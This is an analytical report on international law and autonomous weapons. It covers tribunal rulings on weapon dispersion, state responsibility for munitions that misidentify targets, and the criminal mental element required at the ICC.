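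The defence argued that Zagreb contained military targets, including the defence ministry and the airport. The judges held this irrelevant because a rocket fired from that distance was "incapable of hitting specific targets". With an error of one kilometre in every direction, a rocket aimed at the ministry could land anywhere in an area of about three square kilometres in central Zagreb. Its bomblets covered about two hectares, less than 1% of that area.

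On appeal, the defence relied on documents that gave the Orkan's typical dispersion as 180 by 165 metres. In ICTY (2008), the appeal judges preferred the evidence of an expert who had used the weapon's firing tables to calculate the error at a range of 49 kilometres. The documents didn't explain their smaller figure, and dispersion depends partly on range. The judges added that even the smaller figure would hardly have made the trial judges' finding unreasonable.

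The tribunal's finding about the Orkan depended on both the rocket's characteristics and the firing range, so the same launcher might lawfully fire from much closer at tanks in open country. The judges set no general limit in metres. A dispersion of 1,000 metres was far too much for a cluster warhead over a city, and 180 metres probably was too, but the case doesn't settle whether 50 metres would be acceptable. The tribunal also accepted that judges may infer a direct attack on civilians from the use of an indiscriminate weapon, which bears on the guilt of individuals.

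### The 200-metre standard

In August 1995, Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled Knin and three other towns in the Serb-held part of Croatia. The trial judges tried to infer what the gunners had aimed at from where the shells landed. They accepted that a shell landing within 200 metres of a legitimate target had been fired at it, and treated any shell landing farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. They sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

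The witnesses had given quite different figures, according to the extracts Voudouri compiled in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*. One put the error of 155-millimetre guns at 18 to 60 metres at a distance of 14.5 kilometres, but the Croatian guns were 3.5 to 12.5 kilometres farther away than that. A second gave 70 to 75 metres for 130-millimetre guns. A third thought 400 metres acceptable for a first shot. None gave the trial judges' figure of 200 metres. In 2012 the appeal judges held unanimously that the trial judges had erred because, according to ICTY's *Judgement Summary*, the trial judgment gave no specific reasoning for that figure.

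The number of correctly aimed shells that would fail the 200-metre standard depends heavily on how widely they scatter. If shells scatter around an aimpoint in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s metres in each direction, the share landing more than r metres away is exp(−r²/2s²). The defence counted at least 1,205 shells. If every one had been correctly aimed and s was 50 metres, fewer than one would be expected to land beyond 200 metres. If s was 100 metres, about 163 would be expected to, and under the standard, all of them would have counted as evidence of a crime.

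The defence preferred the 400-metre figure. According to tportal's *Gotovina defence*, it argued that only 13 of the shells had landed beyond that distance, an error rate of about 1%, and that no reasonable court could find the attack unlawful on that basis. But SENSE Centar, which reported on the tribunal, says the trial judges couldn't determine where many of the shells had landed, so the other 1,192 weren't all known to be accurate. Ordinary scatter wouldn't easily explain the 13 either. If 5% of shells landed beyond 200 metres, the formula predicts that only 0.05⁴, or about six in a million, would land beyond 400. The gunners must have made mistakes, used some much less accurate weapons, or aimed at something else.

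The appeal judges disagreed about what else the gunners might have aimed at. The majority thought they could have been firing at moving military vehicles. Because of this possibility and the lack of a dependable margin of error, the majority found reasonable doubt about even the most distant impacts and overturned the convictions. Judge Carmel Agius objected that this assumed the gunners were accurate enough to hit a moving car yet missed fixed targets by hundreds of metres. According to SENSE Centar, Judge Fausto Pocar asked whether the majority thought the right standard was 400 metres, 100 or 0. Agius warned that without any limit on the margin of error, it would be practically impossible to call any attack indiscriminate.

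The dissenters were right that the majority left later courts without a standard, but the unanimous part of the decision is sound and applies directly to autonomous weapons. The prosecution in Martić's case had an expert's calculation for the weapon and range involved, while the judges in Gotovina's case lacked such evidence and had to use a round number. A court that knew only a seeker's average accuracy on its manufacturer's test set would have the same problem, because it would not know how often the seeker errs on the road in question.

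### Is artillery any different?

The ICRC holds that each engagement is an attack that begins at activation, and it gives two reasons. First, only people may make the legal assessments, and by definition no person intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated. Second, states have treated mines the same way. Under the CCW protocol, the "indiscriminate use" of a mine refers to its placement, so the soldier must consider the law when laying the mine, even if it may not explode until weeks later.

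Taken literally, the ICRC's requirement that every possible strike be lawful would rule out every weapon that can err. Elsewhere, the ICRC is less strict. It says users must account for reasonably foreseeable changes, and its proposed treaty would require a user to be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. The less strict reading seems better, although it again leaves open how much risk of error a reasonable user may accept.

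The ICRC is stricter about complex swarms and weapons that rely on machine learning. People can know how these will perform only through "probability distributions tied to anticipated environmental inputs". The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could anticipate the effects of such a weapon well enough to direct or limit them. It concludes that these weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful in every attack.

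A weapon is not indiscriminate merely because its effects are known only as probabilities. If it were, armies could not use howitzers, since gunners also rely on probability distributions to predict where shells will land. Martić's rocket attacks on Zagreb were unlawful because the rockets' distribution was too wide for a city, and the case against Gotovina failed partly because no one had established the distribution of his artillery fire.

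Supporters of the ICRC's position could reply that the two distributions differ in kind, because shells scatter around a point that a person chose, whereas a learned seeker's errors change from one road to the next. This is a good reply, but the objection is now that the probabilities are unknown, rather than that the outcomes are probabilistic. That objection would be strong against a barely tested swarm over a city, but much weaker against a learned seeker that can attack only warships in a stretch of open sea where engineers have tested it thoroughly. The ICRC's conclusion is therefore broader than its argument supports, at least if it covers every weapon that uses machine learning.

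A ban that was too broad could also lead to civilian deaths. Suppose a rocket launcher stands at the edge of a village. Destroying it takes either 60 unguided shells, each with a 2% chance of hitting a house, or two learned munitions, each with a 5% chance. The shells would hit 1.2 houses on average and the learned munitions 0.1. Under Article 57, a commander who had both would have a strong reason to use the learned munitions. But this comparison depends on the 5% figure, and the M85's record is a reason to be cautious about such figures. Without evidence from similar villages, a commander doesn't know that the learned munitions are safer.

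The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would prohibit the use of these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The draft does not use the word "probability". Artillery can meet this standard, and so can a well-tested autonomous weapon in surroundings that its tests covered.

### What lawyers need from engineers

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, since nobody knows yet which attacks it will be used in. According to the ICRC, the weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable enough for the reviewer to anticipate how it will operate.

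The ICRC divides a weapon's performance into the target profile, the sensor, the technology that triggers the strike, and the accuracy of the strike. A reviewer could ask engineers for evidence on each.

| What the reviewer has to establish | Evidence that engineers could supply |
|---|---|
| The target profile describes only military objectives | A list of civilian objects that also match it, such as airport radars of the same model |
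| The sensor detects what the profile describes | Missed and false matches, broken down by weather, light, terrain and enemy countermeasures |
| The weapon strikes only when there is a match | Results for the exact software version, including attempts to fool it |
| The strike lands on the selected object | Dispersion at the intended ranges, and the area that the warhead affects |

A reviewer couldn't answer any of these questions from an overall accuracy figure. A reviewer who saw only the snow-blind munition's 2% average would probably approve it for general use, while one who saw the results broken down by weather could approve it on condition that nobody launches it in snow. The ICRC expects a rigorous review to produce many such restrictions. But a review can't replace the commander's own assessment, because the reviewer doesn't know how many buses will be on the road on the day of the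 attack.

States do not share most of their reviews, and the Geneva draft encourages only a voluntary exchange of practice, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. However, at an expert meeting that the Australian government convened in Geneva in March 2025, after two earlier ones in Sydney, government experts described how their countries carry out reviews. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the Geneva meeting.

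#### When an update needs a new review

The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function or effects. For an autonomous weapon, this includes changes through machine learning to how it selects or engages targets. The Geneva draft sets a higher threshold, calling for a review only if a modification has a "significant impact" on target identification, selection and engagement or on the weapon's anticipated effects.

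Some cases are easy under either test. A new screen layout for the maintenance crew needs no legal review unless it affects how the weapon is used. Adding a radar model to a radar-hunting munition's library does need review, because the munition will then attack objects it previously ignored, some of which may be at airports.

Retraining is harder to assess because the kind of error can change while the average error rate stays the same. Suppose a manufacturer retrains a seeker on new pictures and its error rate stays at 2%. The old version made its mistakes in snow, but the new one mistakes a common type of fuel tanker for a launcher. Restricting the weapon to snow-free weather no longer protects people from its errors, and tanker drivers are now at risk. Someone has to examine the errors in detail even to find out whether the change is significant.

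If a system is updated every month, fully reviewing each version would soon overwhelm a small legal office. A state could instead agree in advance on a set of tests that each version must pass, and have lawyers review any version whose pattern of errors changes, even if the average error rate doesn't. This would work only if the tests included the tanker case.

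## When is a state responsible for what an autonomous weapon does?

Suppose the retrained seeker mistakes a civilian fuel tanker for a launcher, and the munition kills the driver. To succeed in a claim against the state that launched it, the driver's country must show attribution and breach, the two elements in Article 2 of the International Law Commission's (2001) rules. The conduct at issue can be an omission, such as failing to give a warning. With autonomous weapons, attribution is usually easier to show than breach.

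### Whose conduct counts as the state's?

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, whatever the organ's function or rank. Armed forces are organs, so if an army battery launches the munition, the state has launched it. Article 7 extends this to soldiers who exceed their authority or disobey instructions while acting in their official capacity. If a general bans launches in the valley and a lieutenant launches anyway, the strike is still the state's conduct.

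Article 91 of Additional Protocol I may go further, because it makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, the international lawyer Paola Gaeta (2024) notes that some scholars think this covers even what soldiers do as private individuals, because in war it is often unclear whether a soldier is acting privately or for the state.

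None of these rules depends on whether a soldier could steer the weapon. If an army launches a munition that veers off course, stops responding to commands and hits a town, the launch is still the state's act.

The conduct of private persons is not normally attributed to a state. The exceptions are when the law empowers them to exercise governmental authority (Article 5) and when they act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). A state can also become responsible for someone's conduct by later adopting it as its own (Article 11).

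| Who launches the munition | Is the launch the state's conduct? |
|---|---|
| An army battery, under orders | Yes (Article 4) |
| An army battery, against orders | Yes, if the soldiers act in their official capacity (Article 7) |
| A company that the law empowers to guard the border by force | Yes, while it does that work (Article 5) |
| A militia that the state instructed to make this attack | Yes (Article 8) |
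| A militia that the state merely arms and pays | Not for that reason alone |

### Control over militias and contractors

The dispute over how much control Article 8 requires began with Nicaragua v United States (1986). The United States had funded, armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but not for everything the contras did. To be responsible for the contras' violations, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which those violations took place. The contras' general dependence on American support was not enough.

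In 1999, the appeal judges of the Yugoslav tribunal chose a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial for crimes against civilians. They had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on how closely Yugoslavia controlled the Bosnian Serb army. They required "overall control", meaning that Yugoslavia not only financed and equipped the army but also helped plan and supervise its military operations, though it did not need to have ordered each one. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding whether individuals were guilty and which rules of war applied, whereas the ICJ had been deciding whether a state was responsible.

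In 2007 the ICJ returned to the question in the Bosnian Genocide case, which concerned the killing of more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys by Bosnian Serb forces at Srebrenica. It kept its own test, which requires a state to have effective control over each operation in which violations occurred. It said that the overall control test stretched the link between a state and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". It therefore did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, but found that Serbia had failed in its separate duties to prevent the genocide and to punish those who committed it. Jörn Griebel and Milan Plücken accused the court of several serious errors of method, according to *State Responsibility for Acts of Non State Actors*, a reply to them.

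Suppose a state gives a militia 200 loitering munitions, pays its fighters and helps plan its campaign, and the militia then chooses a village on its own and strikes the market. The strike would probably count as the state's conduct under the overall control test, but not under the effective control test unless the state had also directed that particular attack.

An article in Alternatives Humanitaires (July 2026) applies these tests to weapons that use AI. It argues that the looser test from the Tadić case would suit these weapons better, because people have less and less control over them and their software is opaque, which makes it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a violation.

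This argument rests on a confusion between control over people, which both tests measure, and control over a machine. How well a fighter controls a weapon doesn't settle whether a state controls the fighter. A militia fighter who follows every order from a foreign state may launch a munition that nobody can recall, and one who takes orders from no one may steer a drone precisely. If the user is a soldier, neither test is needed.

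The article's argument is stronger if it is limited to militias, since the looser test would reach more of the states that supply them. But an autonomous weapon could sometimes make a state's direction easier to prove. If the supplying state's own technicians loaded the target profile and search area for one particular attack, the munition's files could show this if someone recovers them. Loading the files would also itself be the conduct of a state organ. Similarly, buying a contractor's faulty software and using it in an attack are the state's own conduct, although writing it is normally the company's.

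### Can the machine break the link?

A few scholars have worried that a sufficiently autonomous weapon leaves no human act to attribute to a state. Bérénice Boutin takes this worry seriously in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. She notes that the commission's rules refer only to human conduct, and argues that this conduct must have helped to cause the breach. The conduct of an operator who has no real influence over the outcome may not meet that requirement.

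Boutin then looks for the relevant conduct further up the chain of human decisions. When an air-defence system fires in automatic mode, she points to the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits. When a system only recommends targets, the relevant conduct may be that of the operator or of the people who adopted the system, depending on how much say the operator really had. She finds the human link too weak only for hypothetical future machines that people might come to regard as independent, perhaps sentient, agents. Even then, one could say that the machine acts under the state's direction or control, although she dislikes this solution because it treats a machine as an agent. She concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility.

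Gaeta reaches the same conclusion more directly, by rejecting the requirement of causation altogether. Roberto Ago, on whose reports the commission based its rules, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". Attribution is a legal operation that depends on whether a person was performing a function of the state. Gaeta also finds Boutin inconsistent, because if the decision to deploy is enough for an automatic air-defence system, it should be enough for a more advanced weapon.

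Gaeta has the stronger argument on the commission's own terms, but the dispute is narrower than she suggests. She describes the weapons that Boutin considers a problem as those an operator can't interfere with, whereas Boutin means machines that nobody has built. For every weapon that exists today, both would attribute the strike to the state whose forces used it. The choice between their approaches matters more for what a claimant must prove. Under Boutin's, a claimant may have to identify which decision contributed to the strike, and armies disclose little about such decisions. Under Gaeta's, the claimant only has to show that the armed forces launched the weapon.

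*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Responsibility of States* (Barbosa, 2025) takes the most pessimistic view, concluding that the present rules are insufficient. Barbosa's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous weapons systems and the international responsability of states*, lists 13 issues of concern. Both works propose new attribution rules and strict liability, which would make a state pay without proof of fault. If Gaeta and Boutin are right, the new attribution rules are hardly necessary for a state's own army. Barbosa's doubts are more persuasive on the question of breach.

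### Does a malfunction break the law?

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) rejects any general requirement of fault. Unless the obligation itself includes a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters". Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group, so no state can commit it through a software fault. A malfunction that kills people also doesn't always breach an obligation. In February 1991 a software problem stopped a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia from tracking an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 Americans in their barracks. The United States hadn't attacked anyone unlawfully by failing to intercept the missile.

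The tanker driver's case depends on the wording of Additional Protocol I, under which civilians "shall not be the object of attack". On one reading, the object of an attack is whatever the attackers meant to hit, or honestly and reasonably took for a lawful target. Gaeta cites A.G. Jain and Marko Milanović for the position that the targeting rules leave room for such mistakes. She disagrees, arguing that an honest and reasonable mistake does not prevent a breach of many of these rules, including the ban on attacking civilians.

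| Why the munition hit the tanker | If reasonable mistakes are lawful | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had found the problem, and the army used the munition on that road anyway | Breach | Breach |
| Nobody had tested the new software version | Breach, since relying on it was unreasonable | Breach |
| Competent tests had found nothing | Probably no breach | Breach |

The disagreement therefore matters mainly when a state has done its work well. Barbosa's worry is also most justified in that case, because the driver's family may have no claim under the more lenient reading.

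The lenient reading needs some adjustment to fit an autonomous weapon. When a pilot mistakes a tanker for a launcher, a court can ask whether the pilot's belief about the tanker was reasonable. In this case, nobody held a belief about the tanker. The people who launched the munition believed only that it would distinguish launchers from other vehicles on that road, so that belief has to be reasonable, and the evidence for it is the engineers' test results.

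It also matters whose belief a court examines. The commentary notes that international law treats the state "as a unity", even if national law divides it into separate ministries and agencies. This seems to mean that a state cannot plead ignorance because one office had the knowledge and another launched the weapon. If the army's test centre knows that the seeker does not work in snow, and a battery that was never told fires in a snowstorm, the state has acted with that knowledge. No international court has ruled on whether this reasoning applies to a weapon's test data. Still, it fits the purpose of the rules, which the Stockholm peace-research institute SIPRI (2022) describes as a framework for collective responsibility.

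Under Article 3 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state can't avoid a finding of breach by showing that its own law allowed the conduct. A certificate from its weapons reviewers therefore doesn't bind anyone else, though it may help to show that the state took care.

Besides paying any compensation it owes, a state found in breach must stop the breach. If the fault lies in software, that could mean grounding every munition that runs the same version. Where appropriate, the state must also offer assurances that the breach will not happen again.

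### Force majeure

A state whose munition malfunctions might plead force majeure. Under Article 23, this excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. According to the commentary, an event is unforeseen only if the state did not foresee it and could not easily have done so. The state loses the excuse if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had assumed the risk.

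Most malfunctions would fail one of these conditions. An army that has measured its munition's error rate at 2% can't call the resulting wrong engagements unforeseen. An army that never tested its munition would struggle to use the excuse because it doesn't cover situations caused by a state's own neglect, even if the injury was an accident. The commentary illustrates this with an incident from 1906. A French warship was holding rifle practice near the Chinese harbour of Chefoo when the USS Chattanooga passed through the line of fire, and a bullet mortally wounded one of the Chattanooga's officers. The United States accepted that this was an accident but blamed the French officers for failing to stop the firing, and it obtained reparation.

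Albader (2023) argues that states could never use the plea to justify unintended harm by autonomous weapons. Gaeta says only that they could not easily meet the conditions.

The caution seems right. The commentary's examples of states accepting this kind of excuse include accidental First World War bombings of neutral territory caused by pilots' navigational errors, though the ground for accepting it isn't always clear. The commentary contrasts these with raids caused by the airmen's negligence. German airmen bombed the Swiss town of La Chaux-de-Fonds in 1915 and a French airman bombed Porrentruy in 1917, and in each case the belligerent promised to punish the offenders and pay for the damage.

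The plea would be most likely to succeed today if, for example, lightning damaged a well-built munition in flight, or an enemy took it over by a method that no competent engineer could have guarded against. Armies know that enemies hack and jam weapons, so a successful attack by a familiar method wouldn't qualify. A state can contribute to the event in good faith and keep the excuse, because the commentary rules out the excuse only if the state's role was substantial.

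Under Article 26, neither force majeure nor any other excuse covers the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart. In 2022 the commission listed the basic rules of the law of armed conflict as examples of such norms, without specifying which rules it meant. If the ban on attacking civilians is among them, force majeure can't excuse its breach. Even a state with a valid excuse may have to compensate the victims for material loss, a question Article 27 leaves open.

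### Duties before the launch

A claimant who can't prove that a strike was unlawful may still be able to prove that the state did something wrong earlier. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Mines are autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ never established who had laid these mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known that they were there and did nothing to warn approaching ships.

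For newer weapons, Boutin relies mainly on two duties. Under the Geneva Conventions, states must "respect and ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict, which in her view obliges them to build compliance into a weapon from the design stage. Parties to Additional Protocol I must also carry out a legal review. A state can breach either duty without any strike taking place, because state responsibility doesn't generally depend on damage.

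The duties also apply when a state buys a weapon. It must seek information from the manufacturer and test the weapon, and Boutin accepts neither commercial secrecy nor wilful blindness as an excuse. She adds that a state fails in its duty of diligence if it keeps developing a weapon after learning that the weapon can't comply with the law.

Amoroso (2025), in *The legality of autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law*, explains that legal reviewers traditionally checked whether a weapon belonged to a prohibited category, such as blinding lasers. Because an autonomous weapon completes the targeting cycle by itself, reviewers must now also ask whether, and under what conditions, it can comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality. He thinks present technology can reliably identify tanks, helicopters and objects that emit a known signal, but not a civilian who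 has joined the fighting or a school that has become an arms depot. If a state approved a weapon to identify targets like the last two without strong evidence that it could do so, the approval itself could be a breach.

These duties also have gaps. The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so its requirement to review new weapons does not bind them. Both regularly review their weapons anyway, and some authors infer from such practice that customary law requires reviews, but that is not settled. Outsiders also rarely see a review, so they can seldom show that it was careless. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have violated the law. Such investigations would produce more evidence, but the state under suspicion would collect it.

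### Iran Air Flight 655

No international court has ruled on a modern autonomous weapon attacking the wrong target. In the two closest cases, air-defence crews shot down airliners after misreading their equipment. People decided to fire in both cases, so neither attack was autonomous, but both show how states respond when a machine and its users misidentify a target.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks from many sources and guides the ship's missiles. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

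The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing the whole time and sending a civilian transponder code, but members of the crew had reported a descending F-14 fighter. Fogarty attributed this largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. Some later analysts also blame the way Aegis handled track numbers. It had given the airliner a new number and reused the old one for a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have received accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

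The crew belonged to the US Navy, so the dispute was about breach rather than attribution. Vice-President George Bush told the UN Security Council that the Vincennes had acted in self-defence, and the inquiry considered the captain's decision prudent given what his crew had told him and how little time he had. If a court asks only whether the captain's mistake was reasonable, that is a serious defence. It is much weaker if the court examines the conduct of the state as a whole, because the ship's computers held the aircraft's correct altitude and the people who misreported it were also American sailors. It later emerged that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired.

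Iran sued the United States at the ICJ in May 1989, relying mainly on aviation treaties. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction, and in February 1996 the two governments settled this and other claims for $131.8 million. Of that, $61.8 million went to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage-earner and $150,000 for each of the others. The United States expressed deep regret but paid ex gratia, meaning without admitting legal liability. The court never reached the merits, so it did not decide whether a reasonable mistake excuses a state.

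### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards launched two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which had just left Tehran. All 176 people on board died. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iran denied for three days that it had shot the plane down.

According to the later report by Iran's civil aviation authority, the unit had moved and its crew had failed to realign the system with north. The bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. At a distance of 10 kilometres, an error of 105 degrees puts an aircraft about 16 kilometres from its true position. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the coordination centre, and he fired without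 the required permission.

Iran's explanation of human error does little for its legal position, even if every detail is true. Under Article 7, the lack of permission to fire doesn't matter, because the operator was acting as a member of the armed forces. A force majeure defence would also fail, because the crew's neglect caused the misalignment and the government had left the airspace open to airliners on a night when it expected an American counter-attack. In 2021, a Canadian government forensic team reported that it had found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. It blamed the operator's flawed assumptions and the recklessness and incompetence of senior officials. The same year, an Ontario court found, on the balance of probabilities, that the missile launches were intentional, but Iran had not appeared to defend the case.

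Whether the shootdown was intentional matters especially under the Montreal Convention of 1971, which concerns people who destroy a civil aircraft "unlawfully and intentionally". Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which all lost citizens or residents, sued Iran under this treaty at the ICJ in July 2023. They accuse Iran of failing to prevent such an offence and to prosecute it properly. If the operator sincerely believed he was shooting at a cruise missile, Iran can argue that there was no such offence to prevent.

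The four states opened a second case in January 2024 before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. They rely on Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and doesn't mention intent. The council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the ICJ the following month. By then, more than five years after the shootdown, neither body had ruled on whether Iran was responsible for it.

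## When is the person who launches or builds the weapon criminally liable?

A state may have to answer for the tanker driver's death because staff at its test centre knew something that the soldiers in the battery did not. A criminal court tries individuals, so it can't combine what different people knew. To convict someone, it must find that they had the mental element the crime requires when they acted. It would therefore judge the lieutenant who launched the munition and the engineer who trained its seeker separately, on what each knew and wanted.

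### Two crimes of attack

Article 8 of the Rome Statute lists the war crimes that the International Criminal Court (ICC) can try. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting, and a parallel crime covers attacks on civilian objects. Another is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage anticipated. Under the statute, this last crime applies only in wars between states.

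Additional Protocol I defines similar crimes, but *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, SIPRI, 2022) sets out some differences. The protocol requires death or serious injury, while under the Rome Statute the attack itself is a crime. If a munition aimed at a civilian bus hits it but fails to explode, the attacker can be guilty at the ICC but not under the protocol. ICC prosecutors therefore don't have to prove what caused a death, which helps when the weapon's software is opaque. However, a disproportionate attack is harder to prove at the ICC, because the Rome Statute requires the expected harm to be "clearly" excessive and the protocol doesn't include that word.

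The tanker driver's death doesn't fit either crime well. Nobody aimed at the tanker, so it is hard to say that the lieutenant directed an attack against it. But the munition selected and struck the tanker, so the death also differs from typical incidental harm, such as the death of a driver parked beside a launcher that was hit. Courts have partly addressed this by treating some indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did with Martić's rockets. However, Bo and colleagues point out that neither treaty defines a separate crime of failing to distinguish, so its elements are uncertain. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, though it can be evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians.

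A disproportionate attack is also difficult to prove because the accused must have judged, on the information available, that the harm would be clearly excessive. The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which explain the statute's definitions, make this an exception to a rule that the court quoted in its decision on the charges against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba (ICC, 2009). Under that rule, the accused normally need not have personally made the value judgement in a crime's definition, such as that treatment was "inhumane". Amoroso divides the proportionality assessment into estimating the civilian harm, evaluating the military advantage and comparing the two, and thinks only the first is relatively suitable for a machine. A commander who left the comparison to software might breach the law of armed conflict, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that the commander knew the harm was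 clearly excessive.

### Intent, knowledge and virtual certainty

Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, as published by Public.Law, requires intent and knowledge for every crime the ICC tries, "unless otherwise provided". People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that "it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The same awareness counts as knowledge of the consequence.

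A soldier who sends an autonomous weapon to kill a wounded enemy seems clearly guilty. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, shows that guilt can be disputed even here, because a minority of scholars think the words "intent and knowledge" require the soldier to be nearly certain of the result as well as to want it. On that reading, the less predictable the weapon, the stronger the soldier's defence. Most scholars sensibly reject this reading and hold that someone who means to kill is guilty even if success was unlikely.

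The weapon might also kill a different wounded soldier. English law would transfer the intent to the actual victim, but German courts would convict the attacker of attempting to kill the intended victim and negligently killing the actual one. Greipl thinks the German approach fits the Rome Statute better. The ICC doesn't punish negligence, so under that approach it could convict the attacker only of the attempt.

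Liability is harder to decide when a user foresees civilian deaths but doesn't want them. In 2007, pre-trial judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, interpreted Article 30 to include dolus eventualis, a civil-law concept that covers people who foresee that their conduct may lead to a crime and accept that. The judges in Bemba's case rejected this interpretation in 2009. They required the accused to regard the consequence as virtually certain, and Lubanga's appeal judges adopted the same standard in 2014. The appeal judges observed that Article 30 uses "will" occur, not "may", but that nobody can be absolutely certain about the future. Greipl describes the virtual certainty standard as the court's leading view, and Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) criticises it as increasingly unsuited to autonomous military operations.

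Bemba's case shows how demanding the standard is. He sent his militia to the Central African Republic, where its members killed and raped civilians. The prosecutor argued, among other things, that he knew his troops had committed crimes on earlier operations. The judges didn't accept that this meant he regarded new crimes as virtually certain, so they sent him to trial as a commander rather than as a perpetrator. A militia with a record of crimes is in some ways like a weapon with a known error rate, because the person who sends either one knows harm is likely but not that it will happen this time.

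About 51% of the seeker's flags over the crowded road were wrong. A lieutenant who knows this and still launches a single munition there takes an appalling risk, but 51% is far below virtual certainty.

### Recklessness at the Yugoslavia tribunal

General Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo for much of the war, while its snipers and gunners killed civilians. Trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted him in 2003, and the appeal judges increased his sentence from 20 years to life in 2006. The trial judges held that "wilful" attacks on civilians, which Additional Protocol I punishes, include reckless attacks but not negligent ones. Bo and colleagues report that the tribunal used the same standard in later cases, including that of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, and that the ICRC's commentary on the protocol supports it, though some lawyers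 still dispute it.

People act recklessly if they know that their conduct may cause harm and take the risk without justification. Someone who launches a munition in a snowstorm, knowing that nobody has tested it in snow, may well be reckless even without knowing that it will hit a civilian. But under a recklessness standard, not everyone who uses an imperfect weapon would be a criminal. A commander may be justified in taking a 2% risk of hitting a tanker to destroy a launcher that is about to fire on a town.

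| What the user knows or wants at launch | ICC's leading view | Yugoslavia tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the munition to hit a bus full of civilians | Enough | Enough |
| Doesn't want this, but is virtually certain that it will happen | Enough | Enough |
| Knows of a serious risk and takes it without justification | Not enough | Enough |
| Should have known of the risk but never thought about it | Not enough | Not enough |

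Some lawyers think the ICC could convict reckless attackers without reinterpreting Article 30. That article applies unless the statute provides otherwise, and Article 8 sets its own requirement, "intentionally", which might be broad enough to include dolus eventualis. Marta Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) examines the mental element for indiscriminate attacks with semi-autonomous weapons or AI targeting support. According to the Asser Institute's summary, *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she concludes that even a lower standard would often not be met, because automation changes what people perceive and consider when they decide. For example, an operator who has come to trust a seeker may not consider that it could be wrong, and so cannot have accepted that risk.

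Greipl is more hopeful about dolus eventualis. It could encourage users and developers to adopt clear standards of care, and make it harder for criminals to escape liability by blaming a system's unpredictability. But Greipl acknowledges that a lower standard would apply to everyone tried at the ICC, not only to users of autonomous weapons. Article 22 also requires judges to interpret ambiguous definitions of crimes in favour of the accused. If states want the ICC to punish reckless attacks, amending the statute would be fairer than relying on judges to interpret it broadly.

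### Does near-certainty over 200 launches count?

Suppose a weapon makes a wrong engagement in 2% of launches and the launches are independent. The expected number of wrong engagements in n launches is 0.02n, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Launches | Expected wrong engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 35 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% |
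| 500 | 10 | 99.996% |

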